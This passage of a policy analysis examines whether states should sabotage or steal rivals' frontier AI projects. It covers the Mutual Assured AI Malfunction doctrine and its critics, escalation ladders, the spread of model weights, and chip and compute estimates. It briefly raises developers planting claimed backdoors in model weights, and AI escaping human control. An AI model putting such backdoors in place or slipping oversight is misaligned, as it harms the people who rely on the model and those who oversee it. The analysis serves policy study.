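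How much an attacker stands to lose also depends on the kind of strike. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless, though they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Covert sabotage would put less at risk but would probably also achieve less. Suppose the attacker stood to lose 50 and sabotage removed 30% of the threat. When D is 15%, the gain would be 45 without theft, which is less than the loss, and 57 with both kinds of thief, which is more. Theft can therefore make sabotage worthwhile, as it can open attack, and a government may be much readier to risk losing 50 through sabotage than 150 through open attack.

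### Quantities that nobody can measure

A government would have to estimate D to know which side of the threshold it was on. The experiments on novices and biology experts measure whether AI helps people complete particular tasks. They don't measure the chance that somebody would want to carry out an attack, complete every step, and cause a catastrophe with it. One adviser could defend a D of 7% and another 15%. They would give opposite advice on whether theft strengthens the case for a strike, and no available test would settle the disagreement. An adviser who already wanted a strike could easily choose the higher number.

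Estimates of a and q are also uncertain. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage accepts that protecting AI systems from sophisticated states is very hard, since attackers have enormous resources and need to succeed only once. He still thinks the effort is sometimes worthwhile, including for model weights. If developers follow that advice, the value of a could fall well below 0.8 within a few years.

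Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that AI could help defenders or thieves, and that nobody yet knows which it will help more. They add that operations less ambitious than stealing the weights could erase much of a developer's lead. A state might fail to steal a model but learn enough about the methods to build its own. The formula counts that as a failed theft, so it overstates the leader's safety. The error is smaller for careless groups, because few of them could train a frontier model even if they knew the methods.

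P and D may also rise together, because a model powerful enough to give its developer a lasting military advantage would probably be more dangerous in careless hands. In that case, news of a breakthrough would not clearly move a government to either side of the threshold. News about security would be more informative, because security affects who could get the model.

### Cheaper choices

The formula compares a strike only with doing nothing, but a government usually has other choices. The table shows four alternatives when both kinds of thief have an 80% chance of success and D is 15%. The costs of the three peaceful measures are invented, like the other numbers. Lower totals are better.

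| Choice | Expected loss that remains | Cost of the choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 190 | 0 | 190 |
| Strike | 19 | 150 | 169 |
| Help the rival keep out careless thieves (q falls to 0.1) | 85 | 10 | 95 |
| Prepare for a catastrophe (L falls to 500) | 105 | 40 | 145 |
| Help the rival make its project safer (H falls to 0.02) | 160 | 10 | 170 |

In this example, a strike is better than doing nothing, but helping the rival secure its model is much better still. Making the original project safer achieves less because most of the danger comes from people who steal the model. The ranking would be different if the project itself were the main danger.

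The United States did something comparable in the 1990s, when it paid to secure and dismantle nuclear weapons in the former Soviet Union. Helping a rival protect an AI model would be more awkward, since the helpers would learn about its defences and the rival might suspect them of spying. Demands for better security can also push the rival to concentrate its work at one site that is easier to bomb. But the help would be worthwhile even if it also locked out the helper's own spies. With a and q both at zero, the expected loss is 150 and the total is 160, still less than the total for a strike.

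A state can prepare for the worst without its rival's cooperation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI development takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. They propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Resilience would lower L, and better military defences would lower P. These measures would also help against copies that had already spread, when a strike would achieve little.

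The rival also has reason to cooperate, because a catastrophe would harm it too. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the competition between the United States and China as a series of games. When they play only once, each country does best to sabotage the other, even though both would grow faster if they cooperated. When Root adds risks that accumulate over time, including misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology, cooperation to prevent that spread becomes possible. The dangers that can make a strike attractive may therefore also make an agreement attractive, and an agreement would avoid the losses from a strike.

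A shared danger can sometimes lead rivals to hold back without any agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by staying level with safety research. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

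Two firms that are level with each other and with safety research both do better by pacing if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Here λ (lambda) is the disaster risk from racing, expressed as a constant rate, and g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α (alpha), and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β (beta). If g is 0.5, α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, pacing is better for both firms once the risk reaches about 10% a year. If g is 0.9, a risk of 2% a year is enough, because the firms give up little by keeping level with safety research.

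Each firm might still race because it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, both racing and pacing can be stable when it is intermediate, and only the pacing strategy survives when it is high. A government that wants to strike because it thinks H is very large should therefore ask why its rival is still racing. The rival may disagree about the risk, in which case sharing evidence could achieve more than an attack.

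Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. When the firms can hide new capabilities until release, each can build a larger lead before the other can respond, which makes abandoning restraint more tempting. Spies who report on a rival's unreleased models but don't steal the weights could reduce that temptation without increasing the number of groups that have the models.

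## Deterrence by the threat of mutual sabotage

A threat of sabotage might restrain a rival without anyone having to carry it out. This is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in March 2025. They argue that a rival's superintelligence project endangers other states because the rival could dominate them if it keeps control of the AI, and the AI could destroy everyone if it doesn't. They therefore expect other states to threaten to disable the project before it gets that far, and a government that expects to lose its project has less reason to start it.

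The argument combines the power motive with the safety motive, so a rival can't answer it just by being careful.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect MAIM to arise by default, as states threaten one another's AI projects, and want governments to make the standoff more stable. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers several critics and argues that the standoff only needs to last for some years, until states can verify one another's restraint more reliably.

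### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible actions as a ladder, from least to most severe. A state first spies on the rival's project. It may then sabotage the project covertly, for example by interfering with training so that the model performs badly. Theft of the model's weights is on the same rung as covert sabotage. If covert sabotage fails, the state can move to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres. The top rung is wider hostilities, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

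Starting low gives the rival a chance to back down. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) gives two more reasons to climb gradually: the attacker may not know whether mild measures will work until it tries them, and each step makes its next threat more believable. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers want an international halt to dangerous AI development.)

Strategists call sabotaging a project deterrence by denial, because it persuades the rival that the project will fail. Attacking the rival's ports or power stations would be deterrence by punishment, because the rival would suffer even if its project succeeded. MIRI notes that strategists often consider denial more stable and less likely to escalate, but doubts that sabotage could deny a determined state superintelligence. If sabotage can't, the threat has to rely on the dangerous upper part of the ladder.

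### Conditions for a stable standoff

Nuclear deterrence needed deliberate upkeep, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the same of MAIM. States would have to preserve several conditions:

- Each side can see enough of the other's projects to recognise a dangerous one.
- Projects remain vulnerable to sabotage.
- Each side knows roughly what would provoke the other, and how the other might respond.
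- Large data centres stand far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill few people.
- Inspections help states tell a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary commercial service.
- Only rational actors have dangerous AI capabilities.

Vulnerability is probably the easiest of these to achieve at present. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier development requires hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting a project against all these dangers would take so much time and money that its owner might fall behind.

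Preserving that vulnerability on purpose would be harder, since a government would have to leave one of its most valuable assets exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. If a state took such measures anyway and refused to negotiate, they say, other states would have good evidence of its hostile intentions.

For inspections, they suggest checking the location of chips and using AI to help examine data centres. They consider early work on these methods promising. Arnold (2025) objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that the tools didn't yet exist and might arrive only after AI had passed the critical point.

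### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Mutual assured destruction deters attack because each nuclear power can still devastate the other after a first strike. Under MAIM, a state instead threatens to interrupt a rival's project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja call this pre-emption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

Michael Mazarr of RAND thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy.

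In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective and find that AI sabotage lacks, or may lack, most of them. The table shows four of these features, with Hendrycks and Khoja's replies.

| Nuclear deterrence | Doubts about AI sabotage | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear attack is unmistakable | AI improves gradually, with no obvious moment to respond | Fully automated AI research is one possible threshold, and vague thresholds can also deter |
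| The victim sees the attack in time | Developers could hide projects, and outsiders may misjudge a model's abilities | Transparency and inspections can make projects more visible |
| The victim knows who attacked | An AI-enabled attack may be hard to trace | The risk of sabotage deters even if nobody can trace it |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Sabotage may fail, and the victim can rebuild | MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, and current projects are easy to disrupt |

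The reply about tracing attacks is mostly convincing, since anonymous sabotage can stop a project just as well as an open attack. But the victim must at least suspect sabotage, because a government that blames its own engineers for a failed training run will try again.

### How theft fits into the plan

Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible that developers could protect their models from a superpower's spies. They therefore aim their security measures mainly at terrorists and other rogue actors. They also include the theft of model weights on the escalation ladder, so they in effect accept that superpowers may steal from one another.

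Theft by a superpower can serve the same purpose as sabotage if the superpower mainly fears its rival's power. A comment published below Wildeford and Delaney's essay calls theft "arguably a type of maiming attack", because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft also leaves the victim's project intact, so it may provoke less anger than wrecking a data centre would.

The chance to steal a rival's AI models may avert a war. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its best models.

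But theft does not reduce the other danger in the argument for MAIM, which is loss of control. Copying a rival's system that might escape control leaves the original danger in place and creates a second site where people could lose control. A state worried about an accident would have to interfere with the training. The ladder groups theft with covert sabotage because they are about equally provocative, but they can have opposite effects on safety.

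A model stolen by a superpower may still reach terrorists. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance each year of letting a careless group obtain a copy. The yearly chance of a leak is then 5% with one holder, nearly 10% with two, and about 23% with five. If the second holder is three times as likely to leak the model as the first, the chance with two holders rises to 19%.

A country that steals a model might guard it more carefully than the company that built it. An intelligence agency could keep the model on isolated machines, while the company has to serve millions of customers. But a model that only a few officials can use would do little for the country's economy or armed forces. To match its rival, the country would have to install the model in many more places and give many more people access, which would increase the risk of another theft.

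The plan also assumes security strong enough to stop terrorists but not superpowers. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that supporters of MAIM might deliberately avoid the highest level of cybersecurity. Rivals could then see more of what a laboratory was doing and disrupt it by cyberattack instead of bombing it.

This middle level of security may be hard to maintain. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax, and AI is making weaker attackers more capable. A criminal group with a model like OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra might get through defences that only a state could have beaten a few years earlier, though defenders will have such models too.

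Spying poses a similar problem. Arnold sees a fine line between watching a rival's progress and stealing its secrets to get ahead. A company that discovers an intruder in its network may not know whether they came to observe, steal or prepare sabotage. It will probably try to shut out all intruders, which makes its project harder for rivals to observe.

MAIM's treatment of theft is therefore most coherent when a few superpowers fear one another's power and guard their copies well, and much less coherent when the main danger is an accident or misuse.

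### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and Khoja name one activity that would clearly justify sabotage: the fully automated AI research that Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion.

A rival might notice such a process too late. David Abecassis of MIRI has argued that it could be over in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months or years in most projections. MIRI also points out that a model built to write software will probably be good at AI research too, and that developers can extend a model's abilities after training it. A laboratory could approach full automation through many small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack.

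METR found that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic but could not yet do the most important parts on its own. The threshold can therefore be unclear, and a rival committed to stopping fully automated research would have to decide when the remaining human contribution had become too small to matter.

Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence requires an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no country seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. Similarly, Delaney says Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but the uncertainty still restrains it.

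In Delaney's example, though, both sides can see the aircraft, and only the response is uncertain. With AI, the threatening state may also be unsure whether the rival has done anything dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some thresholds, such as "AGI", are too vague. They expect governments to clarify their limits through talks, or through early acts of sabotage if talks fail.

### Seeing what the rival is doing

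Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, considers observation the weakest part of MAIM because counting chips and data centres misses progress that comes from new algorithms, new model designs and better use of data. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers in January 2025 with a model that cost much less than its American competitors. Progress may also be too sudden or too scattered among laboratories for spies to follow.

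Arnold distinguishes two mistakes a government might make. It might see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and conclude that the rival is trying to build superintelligence, or it might miss a real breakthrough and fall hopelessly behind.

Even fairly accurate spying could produce many false alarms. Suppose that one large project in twenty is a bid for superintelligence, and that spies identify 90% of the real bids but also raise a false alarm over 10% of ordinary projects. Only about 32% of the projects they report would be real bids. If inspections reduced false alarms to 1%, that figure would rise to about 83%, though the spies would still miss one real bid in ten.

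Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because the state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but needs a believable threat to get inspections. The state could threaten other targets, such as projects that aren't dangerous, but that would look more like blackmail.

Ordinary espionage may partly solve this problem. If laboratories are as insecure as Hendrycks and Khoja think, spies could learn enough to make the first threats believable, and the resulting pressure could lead to inspections. This would work less well once laboratories improved their security.

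### Whether the threat would deter

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND critique published soon after the proposal appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that even a believable threat might not stop a rival. The rival would lose about as much by giving up its project as by continuing and being attacked, so it might as well continue.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping AI development. States would direct their threats at the riskiest methods, such as fully automated research, giving rivals a reason to choose safer ones.

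Whether the threat deters a state therefore depends on the state's alternatives. Suppose that a state values winning a race to superintelligence at 100 and slower development at 30, and that either would cost it 10. Its rivals will sabotage its project only if it races. The table shows the state's expected payoff for different chances that the sabotage succeeds.

| Chance that sabotage stops the race | Race | Develop slowly | Give up |
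|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 20 | 0 |
| 60% | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 80% | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 95% | −5 | 20 | 0 |

If the state's only alternative is to give up developing AI, sabotage has to succeed more than 90% of the time to deter it. If the state can develop AI slowly without being attacked, a success rate above 70% is enough. This lower threshold applies only if rivals can tell slow development from fast and leave the slower project alone.

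MIRI doubts that sabotage would stop a project for long. Developers monitor training closely, so they might notice interference early and return to a saved version. An attack on computers spread over many sites would probably miss some. If sabotage only delayed the race, reducing the prize from 100 to 60, racing would still be worth 50.

A delay could matter more when two states are close in AI development. A seven-month delay, equal to the average Chinese lag, would erase most of the American lead if Chinese development continued normally. Sabotage could also do lasting damage by creating doubt. Delaney suggests that China could claim to have planted hidden flaws in American models. Even if the claim was false, American commanders might hesitate to rely on those models in war.

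### The danger of escalation

A state may be able to sabotage its rival but hold back for fear of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China might then prefer risking American dominance to risking nuclear war.

This threat is very similar to the one Hendrycks and Khoja use to show that vague thresholds can deter. If it discourages attacks on power grids, it may also discourage attacks on data centres. Their example supports the general logic of deterrence, but also gives a reason to doubt that anyone would carry out the threats MAIM relies on.

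Rehman and colleagues fear that states would be too quick to attack, and warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". If neither government could tell when its rival was becoming dangerous, each would grow more suspicious and might attack because it had misjudged the other. Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might then be able to prevent the attack, which would give both sides a reason to hurry.

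Hendrycks and Khoja accept that misjudgement could cause conflict, but they blame the race to superintelligence for that risk. They argue that states would fear one another's projects with or without a doctrine, and that agreed steps and inspections would make states' behaviour more predictable. They also reject the charge that MAIM is coercive, arguing that a state seeking complete dominance is the aggressor and that sabotage can be self-defence.

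MAIM didn't create the fear, but if a government adopts the doctrine, its armed forces will probably prepare for sabotage and its rival will notice the preparations. The doctrine could make a crisis safer if both sides understood the steps of escalation, but more dangerous if each thought the other was about to escalate.

### One estimate of the odds

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates a chance of about 25% that MAIM will occur, based on three premises. The first, which Delaney puts at about 70%, is that China expects to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If that is true, Delaney estimates a chance of about 60% that China responds with attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months. If China does so, Delaney estimates a chance of about 60% that the United States backs down instead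 of risking a world war.

Each premise has a serious weakness. Chinese experts may doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, and so fail to see the danger in time. China may expect to keep up by copying or stealing American models, although a shortage of chips could prevent this. American leaders might refuse to back down for fear of looking weak.

Small changes in these judgements could change the estimate a lot. If the prospect of theft reduced the second figure to 40%, the total would fall to 17%. The second premise also requires actual attacks, so the estimate may leave out the greatest successes of deterrence, in which the threat alone persuades the United States to slow down.

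Delaney separately considers whether MAIM would be desirable. It might lead to a negotiated slowdown that gives researchers more time to make AI safe, but it might also lead to nuclear war. If China did nothing, the United States could race ahead with less time for safety and perhaps dominate the future.

Suppose that someone values a safe future dominated by the United States at 100 and one shared with China at 70. If the chance of making AI safe is 50% in a race and 80% after a slowdown, racing is worth 50 and slowing down is worth 56. If they value a future after nuclear war at 10, attempting MAIM is better than racing only when its chance of causing such a war is below 13%. Someone who valued a shared future as highly as an American one would accept a chance of up to about 43%. The numbers are illustrative, but people who agree about the danger of war can still disagree about MAIM because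 they value a shared future differently.

### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would improve its intelligence about the other, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its society better able to withstand cyberattacks, pandemics and other dangers. They could also cooperate against threats both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

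Mazarr expects superintelligence to develop gradually and unevenly, through many separate advances. Even a very capable AI would need time to turn its discoveries into weapons or manufactured goods, so no country would gain complete dominance all at once. He adds that neither American nor Chinese leaders seem to think a sudden defeat is near.

If Mazarr is right, states have little reason to attack in desperation. The acceleration of research at Anthropic makes a slow transition less certain, though faster research doesn't immediately strengthen a country's armed forces. The promises of restraint he proposes would also face the commitment problem Fearon described. Mazarr partly recognises this, since he thinks pledges could be a starting point but could not remove distrust by themselves.

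Frelinger and Mueller take a similar approach in their 2026 AGI Rideout strategy, which relies on resilience and on countering an enemy's AI-enabled forces. In their view, the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage could drive a dangerous race. Their strategy draws on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War, and it is meant to leave later leaders as many choices as possible.

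Resilience may also bring economic benefits. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that even a modest advantage in resilience could grow into a decisive competitive edge in a world where AI accidents are normal.

These proposals conflict with MAIM most directly over the protection of data centres. Under Mazarr's plan, a country would hide, disperse and strengthen its AI infrastructure so that nobody could gain by attacking first, but under MAIM, rivals might see these measures as preparations for a secret bid for dominance. Dispersal could also make theft easier, because more sites would hold copies of the weights and each would need its own guards.

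Wildeford and Delaney describe a more confrontational option, in which the United States would hide and harden its projects and threaten massive retaliation against anyone who attacked them. They acknowledge that this would be risky, but it would keep a decisive American victory possible. The promises of restraint that Mazarr discusses might make similar defences look less threatening.

Another alternative is to stop dangerous development much earlier. MIRI recommends thresholds based on the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily than the abilities of an unfinished model. Stopping earlier would delay some of AI's benefits. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but let people keep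 using current, safe AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a halt unless they could detect and stop violations, so a treaty might still need the threat of sabotage. But a halt would limit what thieves could gain, because laboratories would stop producing more dangerous models.

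## Whether sabotage still works after a model has spread

Destroying the data centre where a company trained a model does nothing to a copy in another country. The copy works as well as the original, and its holder can make more at almost no cost. The futility argument against sabotage therefore holds that once a model's weights have spread, an attacker takes all the risks of a strike and leaves the danger in place. Nuclear material can't be copied, so stealing a kilogram of plutonium leaves the owner with a kilogram less and the thief with only that kilogram.

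After a model has spread, a strike on its developer can still ruin an unfinished training run and wreck the chips, power supply and cooling equipment needed for the next one, delaying the developer. It can't destroy copies held elsewhere, methods that researchers have published, or what engineers remember. Delaney includes assassinations of leading researchers among the measures China might take against American AI. Even these killings would remove little knowledge permanently, because researchers at several competing companies share much of it.

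An attacker who fears the present model has to eliminate every copy that a dangerous person might use, while one who fears the next model has to deprive developers of the means to train it. Those means are large, expensive and impossible to copy.

### Before any theft

A strike can achieve the most while the model is still in training or only one organisation has a copy, so the incentive to strike peaks just before copies spread. The attacker would also have to destroy the saved versions from which training could restart, and a sensible developer keeps those in more than one place.

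The delay depends on how much spare computing power the developer has. If a developer has three equal sites and loses one with four months left in a training run, the other two can finish the run in six months, a delay of only two months. If the developer has a single site and needs 18 months to replace it, the delay is 18 months. An attacker who knows the size of the main site but not the number of spare ones can't tell these cases apart.

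Nobody has good figures for how long sabotage would delay an AI project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists as open research questions how long different countries would need to produce AI chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of AI capability. A developer can also rebuild, as some states have rebuilt nuclear programmes after attacks.

### After one state has stolen the model

If China stole an American model, a strike on either the American laboratory or Chinese data centres would leave the other country's copy intact. A third country that feared an accident would have to stop both projects. Even then, Chinese intelligence officers could keep the weights on ordinary storage equipment that satellites would not detect.

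Attacks on data centres could still limit how many copies the thief runs at once. If one running copy needs 16 chips, 80,000 chips can run 5,000 copies, and destroying half the chips halves that number. A lower limit would matter to a government that feared China's power, but it would do little to prevent misuse, which may need only one copy.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a developer could discourage the use of stolen copies, without finding them, by announcing that it had hidden backdoors in its weights that might expose a thief's own systems to attack. Even a bluff might make a general hesitate, but a criminal who wanted help with a fraud would probably ignore it.

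### After public release

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the weights of a model that anyone can download as "irreversibly proliferated". They think that publishing a model able to help make weapons of mass destruction may be far more dangerous than losing it to a rival superpower. Nobody could realistically destroy all the copies. If 10,000 people each kept a copy, even an attacker with a 99.9% chance of finding and erasing each one would have only about a one in 22,000 chance of erasing them all.

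A government might still attack the developer to prevent the next release. The situation would then resemble the one before any theft, except that the target's competitors could all start from the published weights. Improving an existing model usually takes much less computing power than training one from nothing.

### The arithmetic of several targets

An attacker might face a handful of projects that all have the model or could soon build something similar, a case between a single copy and thousands of downloads. Under the table's assumptions, a strike has a 0.8 probability of stopping any one project, and success against one does not affect success against the others. The chance of stopping all n projects is therefore 0.8ⁿ.

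| Number of projects | Chance of stopping all | Average number that survive | Success rate needed against each for an 80% chance of stopping all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.2 | 80% |
| 5 | 33% | 1 | 95.6% |
| 10 | 11% | 2 | 97.8% |

The attacker would stop eight of ten projects on average. That might satisfy a government worried about a rival's power, since the rival would have lost most of its capacity. But a government worried about a catastrophe has less reason to be satisfied, because a single surviving project could cause one.

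Strikes on different projects may not be independent, which could help the attacker. Projects often use the same software, buy chips from the same supplier or draw power from the same grid, so a method that worked against one might work against all. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the attacker has found a shared weakness and stops every project, and that otherwise each strike independently has a 50% chance of success. The success rate against any one project is still 80%, but the chance of stopping all ten is about 60% instead of 11%.

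Sabotaging one project may make the others harder to sabotage, because the first attack warns their owners, who can disconnect their networks, move their backups and post guards. If the first attack has an 80% chance of success and each later one only 50%, the chance of stopping all five projects is 5%. Attacking them all at once would avoid this problem, but it would take far more preparation, and the victims would be more likely to see it as the start of a war.

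Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could disable most AI projects in a country, however many there were. Delaney describes how the electromagnetic pulse could damage electronics across the continental United States and set AI back by years. But hospitals, water supplies and much else would also lose power, and the United States would have good reason to treat the explosions as a nuclear attack.

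All these calculations assume that the attacker has a complete list of targets. If there is a 30% chance that someone the attacker doesn't know about also has a copy, the chance of stopping everyone can't exceed 70%, however effective the strikes are.

### Computing power as a limit on thieves

The main reply to the futility argument is that most thieves are short of chips, and training a better model takes far more chips than running a stolen one. For example, a training run might occupy 100,000 chips for three months. A group with the 16 chips needed to run one stolen copy would take more than 1,500 years to do the same computing.

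Hendrycks and colleagues stress that governments can locate and control chips much more easily than algorithms or data, because chips are physical objects. They also cite research that found a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. If advanced training needs a great many chips in one place, sabotage could delay new systems, though it can't recall those that have already spread.

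Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of China's largest AI data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) gives Epoch AI's November estimate of its capacity as 81,000 H100-equivalents (each equal to the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip). That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI made the estimate mainly from satellite images. AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment on a roof is a good guide to how much computing power the building can support.

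The 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. An attacker could therefore find the site easily but misjudge by a factor of about two how much computing power destroying it would remove. By the central estimate, the site could complete the training run described above in less than four months.

Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Having so few targets seems to support the reply, but figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Horinger's capacity is only about 4% of that total, and three sites of its size would have about an eighth. Destroying them could disrupt the largest training runs but would leave most of China's computing power untouched, including plenty to run a stolen model.

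American computing power is also spread out. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much of it as China. Colossus 2 alone has more than half as much as all of China had at the end of 2025, but only a few per cent of the American total. Parrack adds that extra computing power increasingly serves as extra staff, because a country can use it to run more AI researchers and more experiments in parallel. A state that stole the best American research model could therefore run far fewer copies of it than its owner.

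China would also find it harder to replace what it lost. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. One obstacle is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China produced in 2028, its output that year would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. The same attack would therefore probably delay a Chinese project longer than an American one, which gives Chinese leaders more to fear from mutual sabotage.

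This disadvantage may shrink. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reports in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Huawei's Horinger site will have the computing power of 141,000 Nvidia H100 chips in early 2028.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Export controls have slowed China's purchases of American chips without stopping them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That is about a third of the country's total and eight times the capacity of Horinger. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because most smuggling probably goes undetected. Indictments and press investigations describe cases that add up to nearly 300,000, though prosecutors have yet to prove many of them in court.

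Trade records also suggest that chips are being smuggled to China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, although trade statistics can disagree for other reasons.

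Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China. Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) explains that this is generally legal if neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company is headquartered in China. American officials suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips also ended up in China, which the company denies. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

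A state that wanted to destroy all the chips available to Chinese developers would therefore have to attack data centres in countries that had no part in the dispute. The United States could deal with rented chips more simply, by tightening its export rules or putting pressure on the owners. For smuggled chips, Hendrycks and colleagues propose a design that stops working unless the supplier regularly authorises it. They don't expect this to be foolproof, and it would not affect the chips that Huawei makes.

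Smuggling weakens the reply to the futility argument but doesn't refute it. The smuggled chips amount to about 3% of the world's AI computing power, so China still has far less than the United States. But the shortage of chips is hardly an obstacle for a small group that has stolen a model. Epoch AI cites press reports of sellers in China who handled dozens of chips a month, and of companies that ordered 200 or 300 at a time, so someone who wanted 16 could probably find a seller.

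### Cheaper training

Better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. If that requirement kept halving about every eight months, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 12,500 in two years and about 1,600 in four. An attacker who could stop such a model today by hitting a few large sites might then have to find hundreds of small ones.

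*Against racing to AGI* objects to mutual sabotage in general on the grounds that attacks on data centres could slow AI progress but would be unlikely to halt it permanently. Improvements in algorithms and hardware don't depend on large groups of chips in particular places. But researchers do need chips to test new methods, so the attacks would probably slow this work too.

Cheaper training also helps the owners of the largest data centres. A developer that still had 100,000 chips in four years could use the better methods to train a much more capable model than today's best. Attacks on the largest sites might therefore keep delaying the most advanced systems, even as smaller laboratories reached the level that first alarmed the attacker. A government that considered that level intolerable would have failed, but one that feared only the most capable system of the day could use sabotage for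 longer.

### Training at many sites

In ordinary training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results so that they all work on the same version of the model. Developers therefore put the chips close together and link them with very fast connections. In distributed training, groups of chips at different sites work separately for a while and then combine their results, so the connections between sites can be slower.

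Spreading a training run over several sites makes it much harder to stop. If a developer split a 90-day run equally over ten sites and an attacker disabled two of them halfway through, the other eight could finish in 56 more days instead of 45, a delay of 11 days. Wildeford and Delaney write that sabotage might fail for this reason, or because the victim could move the work elsewhere or put it underground.

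These defences are slow or costly. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could push a project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. Distributed training may also be less efficient, because the sites work part of the time from slightly different versions of the model.

Governments could decide to keep computing power centralised so that it stays vulnerable to sabotage. A comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests that states might agree to this because they prefer a stable standoff. The agreement would have to cover every country capable of advanced training, and each would be tempted to hide some of its computing power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that rivals can probably see and sabotage one another's projects now because frontier training takes many thousands of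 advanced chips, but warns that this could change.

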